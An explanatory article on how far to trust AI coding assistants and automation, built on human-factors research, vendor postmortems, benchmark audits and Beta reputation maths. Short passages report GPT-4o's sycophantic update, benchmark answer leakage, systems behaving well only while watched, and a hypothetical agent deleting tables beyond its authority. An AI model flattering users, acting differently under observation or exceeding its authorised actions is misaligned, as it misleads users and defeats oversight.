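# Trusting automated systems and AI agents on present performance rather than reputation or record

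## What does it mean to trust a system on its present performance?

Trust on present performance is a rule for deciding how far to depend on an automated system or an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf). A person following the rule gives the system some initial trust, then raises or lowers it according to how well the system works now, regardless of its name, standing or history. The question of how far to trust a system comes from human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might govern people's dealings with automation much as it governs their dealings with each other, and research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators followed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed this research, and much later work has adopted its definitions.

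Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and changes software on request. She has logged its results on 200 tasks, and it got 190 right. The vendor updated the assistant overnight, and this morning it finished a new task. She must decide whether to check the code before it goes into her company's product. Spending time or other resources to check a system's output before acting on it is called verification, and here it would take an hour of her morning.

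Several kinds of information bear on her decision, and people easily confuse them. Her log is a track record, meaning her own data on the assistant's past results, all from the version that ran until last night. Reputation is what other people report or believe, such as ratings, the vendor's brand, a colleague's remark, or the assistant's rank on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Status is the position the assistant holds, such as being her company's officially approved tool. Present performance is how well the current version does the task at hand under current conditions, as shown by recent results. She has no evidence of present performance yet, because the new version has produced only one piece of work and nobody has looked at it.

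Status can give people some reason to trust. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. The company's approval gives a similar reason if someone tested the assistant before granting it, although they would have tested an older version. Reputation can also change how people respond to a machine that has not changed. Lee and See cite an experiment on warning systems by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

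### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does the task, whatever anyone believes. The programmer's trust is what she expects of the assistant this morning. She relies on it if she merges the code without reading it. Its trustworthiness is the share of such tasks that the new version would get right. Nobody knows that share, and 190 in 200 is an estimate for the old version only.

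Trust, by definition, involves a chance of loss. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) point out that nobody needs trust where the outcome is certain or does not matter. For example, a developer would hardly need to trust an AI agent's code if it were for an experiment she meant to delete soon.

Researchers have not always separated the attitude of trust from the act of relying on something. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party, and Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition. Some researchers go further and equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See prefer to treat trust as an attitude because other things also affect whether a person relies on a machine, including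 workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will mistake the effects of these for trust. For example, the programmer may check the assistant's code even though she trusts it, because her team requires a review, or merge the code unread even though she distrusts it, because the release is at noon.

Researchers still differ in how they use the word "trust". Wischnewski and colleagues reserve "reliance" for dealings with inanimate objects and speak of "trust" only where the person credits the machine with intentions and could feel betrayed by it. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list appropriate, warranted and justified trust among the key terms of their systematic review. The rule on present performance applies whichever term is used, because it concerns what a person expects of a system's results.

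### The rule

Trusting a system on its present performance means giving it enough provisional trust at the start to let it work and to see what it does, then raising or lowering that trust based on current results. The trust is specific to the version in use and the kind of task at hand, and a system gets no credit for its name alone.

The reason to start with some trust is that a lack of trust can perpetuate itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. The risk of a trial depends on the system. An operator can watch a system that marks possible targets on a screen and ignore its advice, but has to let an automatic controller run a pump to see how it performs. If the coding assistant only drafts code, the programmer can read the draft and throw it away, but if it puts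 changes onto a live server by itself, she can't see how it performs without bearing the consequences.

The rule excludes trust based on reputation or record alone, so a name, an approval or a log of 200 tasks may still count as evidence about the current version to the extent that this version resembles the one that earned it. How many of the old results should still count after an update requires a separate calculation. A person who follows the rule may not infer "this code is correct" from "this is the assistant I know" without some estimate of how similar last week's assistant and today's are.

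### Muir's stages and the three bases of trust

Muir (1987) gave one of the earliest accounts of trust in machines that researchers still build on. Psychologists of close relationships had described trust as growing in stages, in which a person first finds a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in them. Muir argued that trust in a machine grows through similar stages. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite her for the first stage, in which the operator forms a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict the machine's behaviour. On this account, the programmer might well have reached the stage of faith after 200 tasks. But faith is the judgement least tied to any particular result, so it is a poor guide on the morning after an update.

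Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied how operators responded to faults in an automated system. They proposed that an operator's choice between manual and automatic control depends on trust in the automatic controller and confidence in running the system by hand. They also named three general bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, such as the share of a coding assistant's changes that work. Process is how it does it, such as which underlying model the assistant uses and whether it runs the tests before handing over its code. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. An assistant built for web applications may be a bad choice for heart monitor software, even if it has a good record.

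Muir and Moray tested Muir's order of stages in 1996. They predicted that trust would grow from predictability to faith, but their results suggested the opposite, according to the abstract of *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later study designed to re-examine theirs. Lee and See attribute the reversal to a written description of the automation's purpose, which meant operators could trust it on that basis before they had seen much of its performance. Performance, process and purpose are therefore better understood as kinds of information than as stages, and trust forms on whichever kind is available. Most people who start using new software are in the same position as the operators, because they have a product description on the first day and see results only later.

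Lee and See define the performance basis of trust as the "current and historical operation" of the automation, which combines present performance with track record. Combining them does little harm with a pump controller that works the same way from month to month, because its history is a larger sample of its present performance. But when a coding assistant changes overnight, its present performance can differ from its record, so a person who trusts it "on performance" still has to decide which of the two to rely on.

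The other two bases are still somewhat useful under the rule. If the vendor announces in a release note that it has replaced the underlying model, the programmer has information about process, and she can infer that her 200 results may not apply to the new model. Lee and See also report that without such information, trust can be less stable. Trust with a single basis can be volatile, and trust based on an understanding of an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. How serious this is depends on the system. If the assistant itself is changeable, the programmer wants her trust to change with it, but she does not benefit if her trust collapses after one unlucky result.

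### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly. One is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts the system and how trustworthy it is. They graph it with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and distrust, which Wischnewski and colleagues call under-trust, below it. Suppose the update has made the assistant worse, so that it now gets 80 tasks in 100 right. If the programmer still expects 95, she overtrusts it by 15 points. If rumours of a bad release lead her to expect 50, she under-trusts it by 30.

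Resolution is how finely differences in trustworthiness show up as differences in trust. Suppose a user expects 90 correct results in 100 from a version of an assistant that manages 60, and 94 from a version that manages 99. The versions differ by 39 points, but her expectations differ by only 4. Resolution can be poor even when calibration is good on average. Someone who expects 80 from every version will be right on average if the versions average 80, but may be badly wrong about each of them.

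Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular tasks, components or modes rather than to the whole system. Suppose that 160 of the 200 logged tasks were routine changes and 40 were database migrations (changes to the way a product stores its data), and that the assistant got 158 of the routine changes and 32 of the migrations right. The total is still 190, or 95%, but that figure understates the old version's success rate on routine changes, which was almost 99%, and greatly overstates its rate on migrations, which was 80%. People seem able to make such distinctions. In process-control experiments, operators who saw one controller fail did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

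Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in trustworthiness from moment to moment. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. Lee and See include in this the adjustments people should make when the situation changes in a way that affects the automation, so news of the update is reason enough for the programmer to reconsider her trust, even before anything fails. They compare poor temporal specificity to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable. If her trust lagged two weeks behind the assistant's performance, she would merge unread code for two weeks after a bad update. If the vendor then repaired the assistant, she would start checking every line from a version that no longer needed it.

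The delay can be put into mathematics. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for the way operators' trust changes after a fault. In the simplest equation of that kind,

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ,

T is trust, P is the system's performance on the same scale, and τ is the time constant. Trust moves towards performance at a speed proportional to the gap between them, so it slows as the gap closes. After a sudden and lasting change in performance, trust closes about 63% of the gap in time τ, so a small τ means high temporal specificity.

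How quickly trust should change depends partly on the kind of fault. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation returns to its earlier capability, from chronic ones, which are lasting declines. A network outage that spoils three tasks at ten o'clock is weak evidence about how the assistant will perform at eleven, but a bug introduced by the update will still be there tomorrow. The three spoiled tasks may look the same in the programmer's log either way, so she needs to know something about the cause to tell which kind of fault she has.

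In these terms, the rule on present performance requires trust with high temporal and high functional specificity. "How it performs now" fixes the time, and "the task at hand" fixes the function. Trust based on the assistant's name has neither kind of specificity, because the name is the same before and after the update, and the same whether the assistant is making a routine change or migrating a database. A lifetime average is only slightly better, since ten failures in a row this morning would lower it from 95% to about 90%.

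Lee and See hold that high specificity makes trust more likely to match what a particular part of the system can do at a particular time. High specificity doesn't guarantee calibration, since the programmer could adjust her trust within minutes, task by task, and still expect too much throughout. It also leaves her with less evidence, because the more closely she requires results to match the present case, the fewer she will have. She has 200 results for the assistant, 40 for migrations, and none for migrations since last night.

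### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the system properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See describe misuse as a result of overtrust and disuse as a result of undertrust. They give two examples of misuse from transport. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

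The programmer misuses the assistant if she merges a faulty migration unread because she trusted the old version. She falls into disuse if, after one bad morning, she goes back to writing by hand what the assistant would have done correctly. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, treat poor calibration in either direction as a vulnerability in the interaction between person and machine, not in either one alone. An update can create this vulnerability even when the programmer's habits were sensible with the old version and the new version is adequate for a user who checks its work.

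Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose the assistant also warns of security flaws, that 1 file in 100 has one, and that the assistant catches every flaw but also flags 5% of the clean files. Among 100 files it will give about six warnings, about five of them false. A programmer who learns to dismiss the warnings is responding to what she sees, but sooner or later she will dismiss a real one. Lebiere and colleagues mention a study of anaesthesia in which health workers thought many alarms were false and ignored them, with the same risk of missing a real one.

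Reliance can also go wrong when nobody has misjudged how far to trust the system. Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If the company has the assistant write all the code and leaves the programmer to approve sixty changes an hour, she will let faulty code through however little she trusts the assistant.

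A bad result isn't always a sign of misuse. Lee and See accept that it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong. If a routine change takes an hour to check and a mistake in it takes ten minutes to repair, then even at 80% reliability an unchecked change needs only two minutes of repair on average, and the programmer does well to skip the check. If a migration could destroy customers' records, she should probably spend the hour checking it even if she expects the assistant to be right 99 times in 100.

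## Why should present performance outrank reputation and record?

The argument for ranking present performance above reputation and record has five premises:

1. A person trusts a system in order to predict what it will do on the task at hand.
2. Past results help with that prediction only so far as the system and the conditions have stayed the same.
3. AI systems change without changing their names.
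4. Reputation is second-hand, it averages over other people's tasks, and vendors can buy or game it.
5. People can observe current results.

If all five premises are true, the programmer should give this week's results more weight than the assistant's name, its ratings or her old log whenever they conflict. But each has exceptions where a record or a reputation deserves more weight.

### Trust as prediction

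The programmer wants to know whether this morning's code is correct, and her log matters only as evidence of that. She owes the assistant nothing for its 190 successes, whereas she might owe a colleague with a good record some patience after a bad week.

For some decisions, a long record is more informative than present performance. If her company is choosing an assistant for 300 programmers on a one-year contract, it has to predict performance over thousands of tasks and several versions that do not exist yet. A morning's results with the current version are weak evidence for that prediction. A long record would include how often the vendor's updates made the assistant worse and how quickly the vendor fixed it.

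Trust can influence behaviour as well as predict it. A vendor has more reason to test an update if it expects customers to remember a bad one. If everyone judged the assistant only on current results, the vendor could win its customers back as soon as it fixed a fault, so it would lose less by being careless. The company therefore has a reason to keep a record of the vendor's conduct, even if the programmer can learn little from it about the code on her screen.

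### When past results stop applying

The programmer's log can lose value when her work changes, as well as when the assistant is updated. If she moves to a project in a language the assistant has rarely handled, her log becomes less useful even though the assistant is the same.

The premise should require only that nothing affecting success has changed, since no two tasks are identical. If an update only rearranges the assistant's menus, the log is as good a guide as before, but the programmer often can't tell whether an update changed anything more.

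Some records are still useful after an update. Suppose two of the vendor's first 20 updates made the assistant noticeably worse. Before the programmer has seen any work from the twenty-first, she has reason to think there is roughly a one in ten chance that it is worse too. Her evidence is the record of the vendor's releases, which grows with each update.

When neither the assistant nor the work has changed, the full record should count for more than recent performance, because 200 results are better evidence than the last three. Whether present performance should come first therefore depends a lot on how often AI systems change in ways that affect their performance.

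### Changes under one name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that performance on some tasks had changed considerably in three months.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the following year it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name. It began rolling out the sycophantic update on 24 April 2025. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who had found GPT-4o's advice sound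 for months could not have told from the name that this experience no longer applied.

The cause lay in the training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So even the developer, which knew the old version well and had tested each part of the new one, did not foresee how the new version would behave.

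A system can also get worse without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three faults in the infrastructure running them. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, until a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

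Such a decline can be short. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the same name through one that lasted 56.5 hours. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a notice in which Anthropic dated the drop in quality from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August.

The faults affected some users more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so after one misdirected request, a user's follow-up requests were likely to reach the same wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. If a user's last few answers had been poor, they were therefore better evidence about the next one than Claude's average quality that week or the experience of a friend who used it through Amazon.

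Changes to the product around a model can have similar effects. Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the model's default amount of reasoning to reduce waiting times. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn, so the assistant remembered less and less of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages, which reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. Programmers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so for several weeks Opus 4.6 performed worse in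 Claude Code than it did through the interface.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check figures such as the 30%. But the companies had little reason to invent faults in their own products, and the cases are enough to show that hosted AI systems can change in important ways while keeping the same name. It is harder to know how often this happens, since a company is unlikely to report a decline that nobody noticed. The premise is also weaker for a model that a user runs on her own computer, because its files stay the same until she replaces them.

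### Benchmark rank as reputation

People who choose a coding assistant often look at its benchmark rank, which is a numerical form of reputation. SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. To solve a problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes all the grading tests, which the model can't see.

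OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and in February 2026 advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers judged that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution using any other name would fail. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

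OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. For at least some problems, every model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. One sign of this was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A buyer who saw one assistant a few points ahead of another could not tell whether it was better at programming or had seen more of the answers.

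OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human-supervised AI agents identified 200 of the tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were strict enough to reject correct solutions and others loose enough to pass incomplete ones, so a score could be too low or too high. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

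OpenAI competes with the other companies that these benchmarks rank, so it is not a neutral judge. However, its evidence of leaked answers covered its own model too. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the older benchmark independently, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

A sound benchmark would still be second-hand evidence. A score on 12 Python projects is an average over other people's tasks, and the programmer wants to know how well the system will migrate her own company's data. Vendors can also buy reputation more directly, through advertising or paid reviews.

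Reputation is more useful when it consists of recent reports about the same version and the same kind of work, because these reports are evidence of present performance that other people have gathered. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the faults of 2026, which its own tests had not reproduced at first. A programmer who read such reports in March would have been warned before her own log contained enough failures to alarm her.

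General reputation can outlast the fault that caused it. On 24 April 2026, four days after Anthropic's last fix, Fortune (2026) described a continuing backlash against Claude Code. Several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anyone who rejected Claude Code on that basis in late April was judging it partly by faults Anthropic had already fixed.

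### What users can observe

The claim that people can observe current results is the weakest of the five premises. The programmer can see that the assistant has finished a task, but she has to spend an hour checking to know whether the code is right. Some mistakes show up at once, when the code fails to run, but others, such as a security flaw, may stay hidden for months.

She also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Everyone involved was looking at current results, but people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them,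 so their approval was a poor measure of whether its advice was good.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when its tests missed a decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In 2026 it tested its new length instruction for several weeks and saw no decline. After the release, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

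A single user would find it very hard to notice a change of that size. If an update cut the assistant's success rate from 95% to 92%, the programmer should expect eight failures in her next 100 tasks instead of five. But an assistant that was still right 95% of the time would, by chance, fail eight or more times in about one in eight batches of 100 tasks. Rare failures are even harder to notice, and so is bad behaviour that a system avoids only while someone is watching.

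The argument is therefore strongest for someone in the programmer's position. She has to act on one piece of work from a hosted system that may have changed overnight, and she can check the work within an hour. The argument is weaker for people who have better reasons to rely on a record, such as a buyer signing a long contract, the operator of a pump controller that has not changed in years, or anyone whose system makes mistakes that take months to appear.

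### Trust before there are any results

A new system has no results to judge, so a person who follows the rule needs another basis for her initial trust. In 1996 the organisational researchers Meyerson, Weick and Kramer wrote about a similar problem in temporary teams such as film crews, whose members have to depend on one another at once and may part before they get to know each other. They called the trust in these teams "swift trust". Members base it on one another's roles and professions, act as though it were justified, and adjust it as the work goes on.

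The programmer can treat a new assistant the same way. On the first day, her company's approval and her knowledge of similar assistants are the best evidence she has, but they should matter much less once she has 50 results from the current version.

How much initial trust she needs depends on what she could lose. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined this problem for software agents that hand tasks to one another. In their simplest case, an agent pays another agent a fee *C* for a task whether or not it succeeds. If *p* is the probability of success, and success and failure are worth *S* and *F* to the agent that hands over the task, its expected gain is

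p(S − C) + (1 − p)(F − C).

The agent should delegate only if it expects to gain more than it would by doing nothing. In Burnett and colleagues' simulation, success was worth 12, failure −1, and doing nothing 0. High effort required a fee of 3, so the expected gain was 13*p* − 4, where *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance of success. That is positive if *p* is above about 0.31, so an agent that knew nothing about a newcomer and set *p* at one half would still give it the task. If failure were worth −50 instead, the expected gain would be 62*p* − 53, and *p* would have to be above about 0.85. The newcomer would get no work, so *p* would stay at one half. Burnett and colleagues describe a society of agents in this condition as paralysed.

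Under one proposal, an agent can deal with a newcomer in three ways. It can pay the newcomer according to its results, monitor it at some cost to see how much effort it puts in, or rely on its concern for its reputation, since a newcomer that does badly now will have to accept lower pay later. In this model, the agent estimates how much one more good or bad result would change its view of the newcomer, and it monitors only if that information is worth more than the cost. One result changes that view a lot when there are few others, so monitoring is most valuable at the start.

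Burnett and colleagues tested the model with 40 agents that handed out tasks and 500 that performed them. The agents worked in short-lived groups, and at each of 500 steps every agent had a 1% chance of being replaced by a newcomer. Agents that relied on general trust alone gained 1.8 per interaction on average. Those that could also tie payment to results, but could not monitor, gained roughly nothing, because they never learned how effort affected results. With monitoring, the gain rose to about 2.4, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. Monitoring became less common as agents learned about one another, but it never stopped, because newcomers kept arriving.

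The reputation result supports the point that trust can influence behaviour as well as predict it. But the simulated agents were designed to care about their future pay. A coding assistant will not work harder because the programmer offers it more money, so incentives have to target the vendor, perhaps through a contract that gives refunds for failures. Monitoring applies more directly to coding assistants. The programmer can read every change at first and fewer as her log grows. After an update, the assistant is much like a newcomer, so she should go back to reading every change for a while.

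### Is trust under constant review still trust?

Some philosophers would object that a person who keeps reviewing a system's results does not trust it. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance. To trust someone, on her account, is to depend on their good will and accept that they could do harm. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), describes trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence, which leads the one who trusts to interpret that person's actions favourably. A reviewer who is ready to lower her trust after every bad result has given up that favourable interpretation.

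Baier also thought that scrutiny could damage trust, calling trust "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots". She meant inspection of people's motives for trusting and being trustworthy, and she did not discuss machines. Still, the objection applies easily to checking results. Someone who checks a friend's every statement has stopped trusting the friend, and the friend may well resent it.

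Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, extends the objection to things without motives. He argues that one form of trust is relying on something without questioning its reliability, and that people can trust ropes, calendars and the ground in this way. Someone who tests each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it. By this standard, the programmer who reads all the assistant's code relies on the assistant without trusting it.

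One reply is that relying on a tool does not require trust of either kind. The programmer can check the assistant's work without damaging a relationship, because the assistant does not resent inspection. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires neither good will nor an end to questioning. Even trust in people may not require good will. Nguyen cites O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for professionalism. Nguyen's example of an old climbing rope also fits the rule. The climber needs to know whether this rope is still sound after its use and abuse, whatever the manufacturer intended. A hundred held falls give a rope an excellent record, but they also wear it.

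This reply answers the question of what to call the attitude, but constant questioning still takes time and attention. People delegate work partly so that they can stop thinking about it. Nguyen argues that people, with their limited minds, often have to adopt an unquestioning attitude to cope. If the programmer spends an hour checking each task she could have done herself in an hour, the assistant has saved her no time. She has to let some work through unread, and when she does, she trusts the assistant in Nguyen's sense. His account allows for occasional checks, since a person can be generally disposed not to question something and still question it sometimes. She can review every update and a weekly sample of the work, and otherwise leave the assistant alone, but she will miss faults that arise between reviews.

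Checking also depends on trust in something else. When the programmer runs tests on the assistant's code, she assumes that the tests, the compiler and her own eyes work. She can check any of these, but only by relying on other things. *Hinge trust* (2025), which draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, more generally describes a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. If that is right, nobody can check everything at once, and the rule can apply only to some of the things a person depends on.

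The comparison with a tool is less convincing when an AI agent has to use its own judgement. Baier argues that when we trust someone, we usually give them discretion over something we care about, and that the more discretion they have, the less clear it is when they have failed. She mentions a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The child may be safe, but the babysitter has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. An agent told to tidy a database might delete tables that nobody appeared to be using. Even if no error appears that day, the programmer cannot tell from the result alone whether the agent did well, because she must first decide what she had authorised it to do. Baier also points out that discretion makes it possible to conceal harm. A run of apparently good results is therefore weaker evidence about an agent with wide powers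 than about a rope.

Finally, users can also trust or distrust the people behind a system. Fortune reported that users of Claude Code complained to and about Anthropic in 2026, and that some said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, which is a complaint about how the company treated them. Baier counts firms among the parties that people can trust, and the programmer trusts her vendor in roughly this sense if she expects it to announce changes and admit faults. She can review the assistant's code whenever she likes, but she cannot inspect the vendor's servers, and she may not learn until long afterwards that the vendor has withheld something.

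## How much of the past should count?

Suppose the programmer has now checked the updated assistant's first ten tasks, and six were right. The old version got 190 out of 200 right. She would expect the assistant to get about 93% of its tasks right based on the whole log, or about 60% based on the new version alone. She can also combine the two by weighting each past result, from 1 if it is as good a guide to the next task as a result from this morning, down to 0 if it is no guide at all. The right weights depend mainly on how fast the assistant changes.

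### Estimating reliability from a log

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant gets the next task right. Suppose that before seeing any results the programmer considers every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. After *r* successes and *s* failures, Bayes' theorem makes each value of *p* plausible in proportion to

p^r (1 − p)^s.

Statisticians call a curve of this shape a Beta distribution. Its mean, which is her best estimate of the chance of success on the next task, is

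(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log. With no results the estimate is one half, and after a single success it is two thirds, so she does not expect perfection from an assistant she has seen work once. The old version's log gives an estimate of 191/202, or 0.95. Adding the ten new results gives 197/212, or 0.93. The new results alone give 7/12, or 0.58, close to their raw success rate of 0.60.

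*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this estimate for rating traders in online markets. It is a standard for tallying a record carefully, and people may update their trust differently. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) models people's actual trust with a version that weights successes and failures separately.

The estimate does not show how much evidence lies behind it. An assistant that got 5 tasks right out of 10 and one that got 100 right out of 200 both score one half. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a separate measure of confidence beside the score. One such measure is the uncertainty 2/(r + s + 2), which is 1 with no results, 0.17 after ten and below 0.01 after 210. But it depends only on the number of results, so the last figure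 should not reassure the programmer much when 200 of the 210 results came from another version.

The estimate also assumes that *p* is fixed and that results are independent given *p*. Anthropic's "sticky" routing fault broke the second assumption because it tended to affect one request after another. Ten failures from one cause are weaker evidence about the assistant than ten independent failures.

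### When to check

Whether 0.93 is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that checking a task costs 1 unit and catches every error, and that an uncaught error costs 10. If the programmer skips the check, she expects to lose 10(1 − *p*). That is more than the cost of checking whenever *p* is below 0.9. In general, if a check costs *c* and an uncaught error costs *L*, she should check whenever

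p < 1 − c/L.

At 93% accuracy, a programmer who skips the check loses an average of 0.7 units per task, less than the 1 unit she loses by checking, so she should skip it. At 60% accuracy, she loses 4 units per task by skipping, so she should check. If the new version gets 60% of tasks right, a programmer who relies on the full record will therefore lose 3 units more per task than one who checks.

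If an assistant with a 95% record gets only six of its latest ten answers right, the full record is a poor guide to its present performance. An assistant that was still right 95% of the time would get six or fewer right in about one of every thousand batches of ten.

Checking also produces evidence. If the programmer stops checking, she learns only about the errors that show up without a check, so she has some reason to check even when her estimate is a little above the threshold. Burnett and colleagues' simulated agents monitored newcomers for this reason.

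### Forgetting factors

Jøsang and Ismail wanted old feedback to count for less because a trader's behaviour may change. In their scheme, the programmer keeps running totals of successes and failures. Each time a result arrives, she multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, and then adds 1 to the matching total. A result that is *n* tasks old has a weight of λⁿ, so every result counts equally if λ is 1, and only the latest counts if λ is 0. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting λ by how quickly one expects the trader to change.

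The weights of a long log add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a factor of 0.9 gives a memory of about ten tasks. This memory has no sharp edge, and older results still count a little. In the programmer's case, the ten new results have a total weight of 6.5 and the 200 old ones a total weight of 3.5. If the failures are spread evenly within each group, the weighted share of successes is

(6.5 × 0.60 + 3.5 × 0.95) / 10 ≈ 0.72.

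The weighted share is 0.69 when the uniform prior's imaginary success and failure are included. It is well below 0.9 with or without them, so she would skip the check only if she relied on the full record rather than the last ten tasks or the weighted log. The order of the new results also matters. The weighted share is 0.80 if the four failures came first and six successes followed, and 0.64 if the failures came last.

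Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the effect of forgetting with a trader who receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the estimate reaches 0.96 after the good ratings and falls only to 0.50 by the end. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it reaches only 0.91, drops below 0.50 after seven bad ratings, and ends at 0.14. Faster forgetting, with a factor of 0.7, would bring it to only 0.81 after the good ratings. Faster forgetting makes the estimate respond sooner but keeps it further from certainty, because the totals never contain much evidence.

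This limit can make the programmer check too often. With a factor of 0.9 and a uniform prior, the estimate can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.917, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. One failure takes it below 0.9, and the assistant then needs 16 successes in a row to bring it back. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting 16 in a row right. The programmer would therefore check more than half of its tasks, although at that reliability she doesn't need to check any.

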